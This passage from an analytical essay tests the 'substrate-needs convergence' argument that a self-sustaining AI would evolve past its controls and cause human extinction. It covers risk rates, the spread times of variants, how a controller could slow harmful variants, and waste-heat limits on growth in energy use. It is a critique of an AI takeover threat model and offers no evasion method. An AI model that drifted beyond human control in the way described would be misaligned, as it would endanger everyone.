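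The third row shows that a risk can remain above zero forever without making extinction certain. The risk might fall like this if, for example, the AI learned from near misses and improved its safeguards. Mitchell Porter, who defended the possibility of restraint in the comments on *The Control Problem*, suggested that superhuman robustness might make failure so rare that nobody would expect it even on geological timescales.

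The yearly risk can also fall without any improvement in the AI, because unsafe systems tend to fail early. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be completely safe or to have a 1 percent risk of failure each year. The risk in the first year is 0.5 percent, but the total risk over all time never exceeds 50 percent. If people are still alive after 500 years, the AI is more than 99 percent likely to be the safe kind.

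Advocates of substrate-needs convergence would expect a pattern like the last row, because they think variants accumulate and controls wear away. In that row the total risk is still only about 1.5 percent after 250 years, so a long record without failure would be poor evidence of safety. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect the risk to rise, or at least not to fall fast enough to keep eventual failure from becoming certain. Repetition alone doesn't provide one, and advocates again rely on step 5, the claim that selection must overpower control.

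Keeping the total risk below one in a thousand over 500 years would require an average yearly risk below about one in 500,000, and nobody knows how to show that a self-sustaining AI would meet that standard. This supports the claim that such an AI can't be contained, but not the claim of convergence.

### Where the figure of 500 years comes from

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of a self-sustaining AI would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* similarly says "at most hundreds of years", although organic life took at least 3.4 billion years to produce a species that could kill all humans. Ellen gives four main reasons for the difference:

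- Machines would start with many ready-made functions, copied from people through training data and engineers' designs, including functions that help people kill on a large scale.
- Software can spread in milliseconds, whereas an idea takes hours to spread between people.
- Factories can reproduce hardware in weeks, whereas people take decades to reproduce.
- The Earth is much further from what machines would favour than from what people need, so machines would change it in larger steps.

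Ellen adds that these factors would compound, with greater capacity helping the parts to maintain themselves and multiply, which would increase their capacity further.

The reasons make it plausible that machines would evolve faster than animals, but they do not establish how many years it would take. If machines reproduce monthly and people every 25 years, machines are 300 times faster, and dividing 3.4 billion years by 300 gives about 11 million years. If software spreads in a millisecond and ideas take an hour, the ratio is 3.6 million and the result is about 940 years. Dividing by the product of the two ratios gives about three years.

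Slow reproduction is also a poor explanation for those 3.4 billion years. For most of that time all life was microscopic, and many microbes can reproduce within hours, much faster than Ellen's hardware. The ready-made functions are a better reason to expect a shorter time, since machines would not have to evolve anything like eyes, brains or chemistry from scratch. The fourth reason depends on whether machines would benefit from changing the whole planet, which is doubtful in the case of the climate and the air.

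When a commenter asked about speed, Ellen offered the 3.4 billion years as an initial upper bound. But nobody was trying to prevent evolution during that time, so the figure doesn't limit how long a controller could keep harmful variants from spreading, if it can stop them at all.

The 500-year figure is an estimate without a published derivation. Ellen acknowledges that nobody has done the calculation, writing that "actual rate calculations" are "above my paygrade". Landry and Anders Sandberg had planned to work through some of Landry's reasoning at a workshop, but were distracted by other discussions.

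### How long a variant takes to spread

Part of the missing calculation is standard biology. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky gives a formula for the average time that an advantageous variant takes to spread through a whole population, if it spreads at all:

generations = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*

*N* is the size of the population and *s* is the fitness advantage. In each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s*. To get from a single carrier to a single non-carrier, the ratio has to grow from about 1/*N* to about *N*, a factor of *N*². Taking logarithms gives the formula.

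A variant with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000 and 875 to spread through one of 500,000. Making the population five times larger therefore adds only 14 percent to the time, while halving the advantage doubles it.

Yudkowsky used these figures to show how slow evolution is. A gene can spread only by its own reproduction, as if Henry Ford had to sell each car before he could buy the parts for 1.01 more, with no investors or imitators. A programmer, by contrast, can post useful code on the Internet. Ellen replies that machines would have the Internet too, and the length of a generation does make an enormous difference. The table applies the formula to a billion machines or programs.

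| Time between copies | 3% advantage | 0.01% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years, about one human generation | 35,000 years | 10 million years |
| 5 years | 6,900 years | 2.1 million years |
| 1 month | 115 years | 35,000 years |
| 1 day | 3.8 years | 1,100 years |
| 1 hour | 58 days | 47 years |

Ellen's figure of weeks for hardware is the time it takes to make a part. In a population of constant size, a new part gets a place only when an old one fails, so how fast a variant spreads depends on how long parts last. If machines last five years, there are only 100 rounds of replacement in 500 years. A variant with a 3 percent advantage that began on one machine in a billion would by then be on about 19 of them. To take over in that time, it would need an advantage of about 51 percent. Variants could spread faster while the number of machines was growing rapidly, but that growth would eventually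 have to stop.

A program that copied itself every hour would outcompete its rivals within 500 years with an advantage of even 0.01 percent, if nothing interfered and the advantage lasted. The 500-year estimate is therefore much more plausible for software than for slowly replaced hardware, but a central controller also has more power over which software spreads than over which hardware does.

Control that is too weak to stop a variant can still delay it. To eliminate a variant with a 3 percent advantage, the system must catch 2.9 percent of its carriers in each cycle. If it catches only 2.5 percent, the variant survives, but its net advantage falls to about 0.4 percent and it takes roughly seven times as long to spread. With monthly copying, the spread takes about 800 years instead of 115.

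The formula assumes that chance doesn't eliminate the variant early on and that its advantage stays the same. Ellen rejects the second assumption because a variant's usefulness changes with its surroundings. This is a reasonable objection to Yudkowsky's figures, but it doesn't make Landry's figure of 500 years easier to support, since a changing advantage could speed up the spread or reverse it. The formula also gives the time for only one variant to spread, and that variant may be harmless. Nobody has estimated how many variants would have to spread before people were in danger.

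### Whether growing energy use would melt lead

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* supports the short timeline with a trend in energy use. According to the essay, technology's energy use has closely followed an exponential curve for about 1,000 years, and if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years.

Waste heat is a real limit, because the planet can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give an equation for the balance. With today's sunlight, reflectivity and average temperature of 288 kelvins (about 15 °C), it becomes

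(*T* / 288)⁴ = 1 + *Q* / 238

where *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins and *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square metre. At present *Q* is only about 0.04, which is negligible beside the warming from greenhouse gases.

Lead melts at about 601 kelvins, or 327 °C. To reach that temperature, *Q* would have to be about 4,260 watts per square metre, or 2.2 × 10^18 watts over the whole Earth. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts, so its energy use would have to grow roughly 110,000-fold. To do so within 400 years, it would have to grow about 3 percent a year. People or machines would then be using about 12 times as much power as the Earth intercepts in sunlight. If the hot surface radiated straight into space, without today's greenhouse effect, the multiple would be about 20 and the growth rate still close to 3 percent.

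| Yearly growth | Surface 12 °C warmer | Surface at 100 °C | Surface melts lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 years | 940 years | 1,170 years |
| 2% | 350 years | 470 years | 590 years |
| 3% | 240 years | 310 years | 390 years |

The arithmetic in the claim is therefore correct if energy use grows by 3 percent a year, but the history behind it is wrong. If energy use had grown at that rate for the past 1,000 years, everyone on Earth would have shared about three watts at the start, but one human body at rest uses more than 80. Balbi and Lingam's figures for 1800 and 2022 imply average growth of about 1.5 percent a year, although they use 2 percent as typical of the industrial era. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011) reports growth of 2.9 percent a year since 1650, but only for the United States. The physicist Tom Murphy assumed that world energy use would grow tenfold each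 century, or about 2.3 percent a year. UC San Diego reports that on this assumption Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

AI could speed up the growth in energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, call the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C the "Kelvin limit", and argue that greater efficiency cannot get around it. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) quotes their estimate that the limit would arrive in 67 years if energy demand grew by 15 percent a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use. But AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's use grew, it would have to keep growing by 15 percent every year for about a century to reach the limit.

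These calculations show that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing exponentially for many more centuries. They give no evidence for substrate-needs convergence in particular, because they do not include selection, variants or any difference between what machines and people need. An economy run entirely by people would face the same limit. The growth will most likely slow down, but the calculations do not show whether this will happen through planning or collapse.

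A self-sustaining AI would also have its own reason to stop long before lead melted, because ordinary chips work only up to about 70 °C. The advocates' better point is that people would reach their limit first. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that warming of about 12 °C would make large areas of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 3 percent growth, the average surface temperature would take roughly another 60 years to reach 70 °C, and until then the machines would have no need of their own to stop.

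Ground-based solar power would cause less warming, because most of the sunlight it uses would have heated the Earth anyway. But dark panels also absorb light that the ground and clouds would have reflected. By the same equation, a planet that absorbed all its sunlight would have an average temperature of about 42 °C. That is well below the melting point of lead but far too hot for people, so even an AI that used only ground-based solar power would have to limit its growth to keep the Earth habitable for them.

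### What a long delay would change

The commenter chasmani came to think convergence might be inevitable eventually, but told Linda Linsefors that people might be able to accept it if it were expected to take long enough. This is a serious objection to the conclusion that nobody should ever build a self-sustaining AI.

If an AI had a constant one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, extinction would eventually be certain, but the average wait would be a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's long survival to estimate that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 87,000. If the real figure were close to that limit and the AI halved it, the AI would prevent more than five times as much risk as it added. Refusing to build it would make extinction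 more likely, even if convergence were true.

The advocates' conclusion is much stronger if extinction comes in 500 years. Extinction after 20 generations would still prevent everything people might have done later, and few benefits could make up for that. The commenter doubted that selection would have any effect before the sun explodes, and Ellen asked whether intuition was good enough when everyone's life was at stake. The question applies equally to Landry's estimate, although someone who proposes to build a dangerous machine has more to prove than someone who advises against it.

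A delay also helps only while people can still stop the system. In that time they could study the drift, improve the controls or replace the system. If the machines became impossible to shut down after 50 years and killed everyone after 500, people would have 50 years to act. They could not work out that earlier deadline even from a good estimate of the time to extinction.
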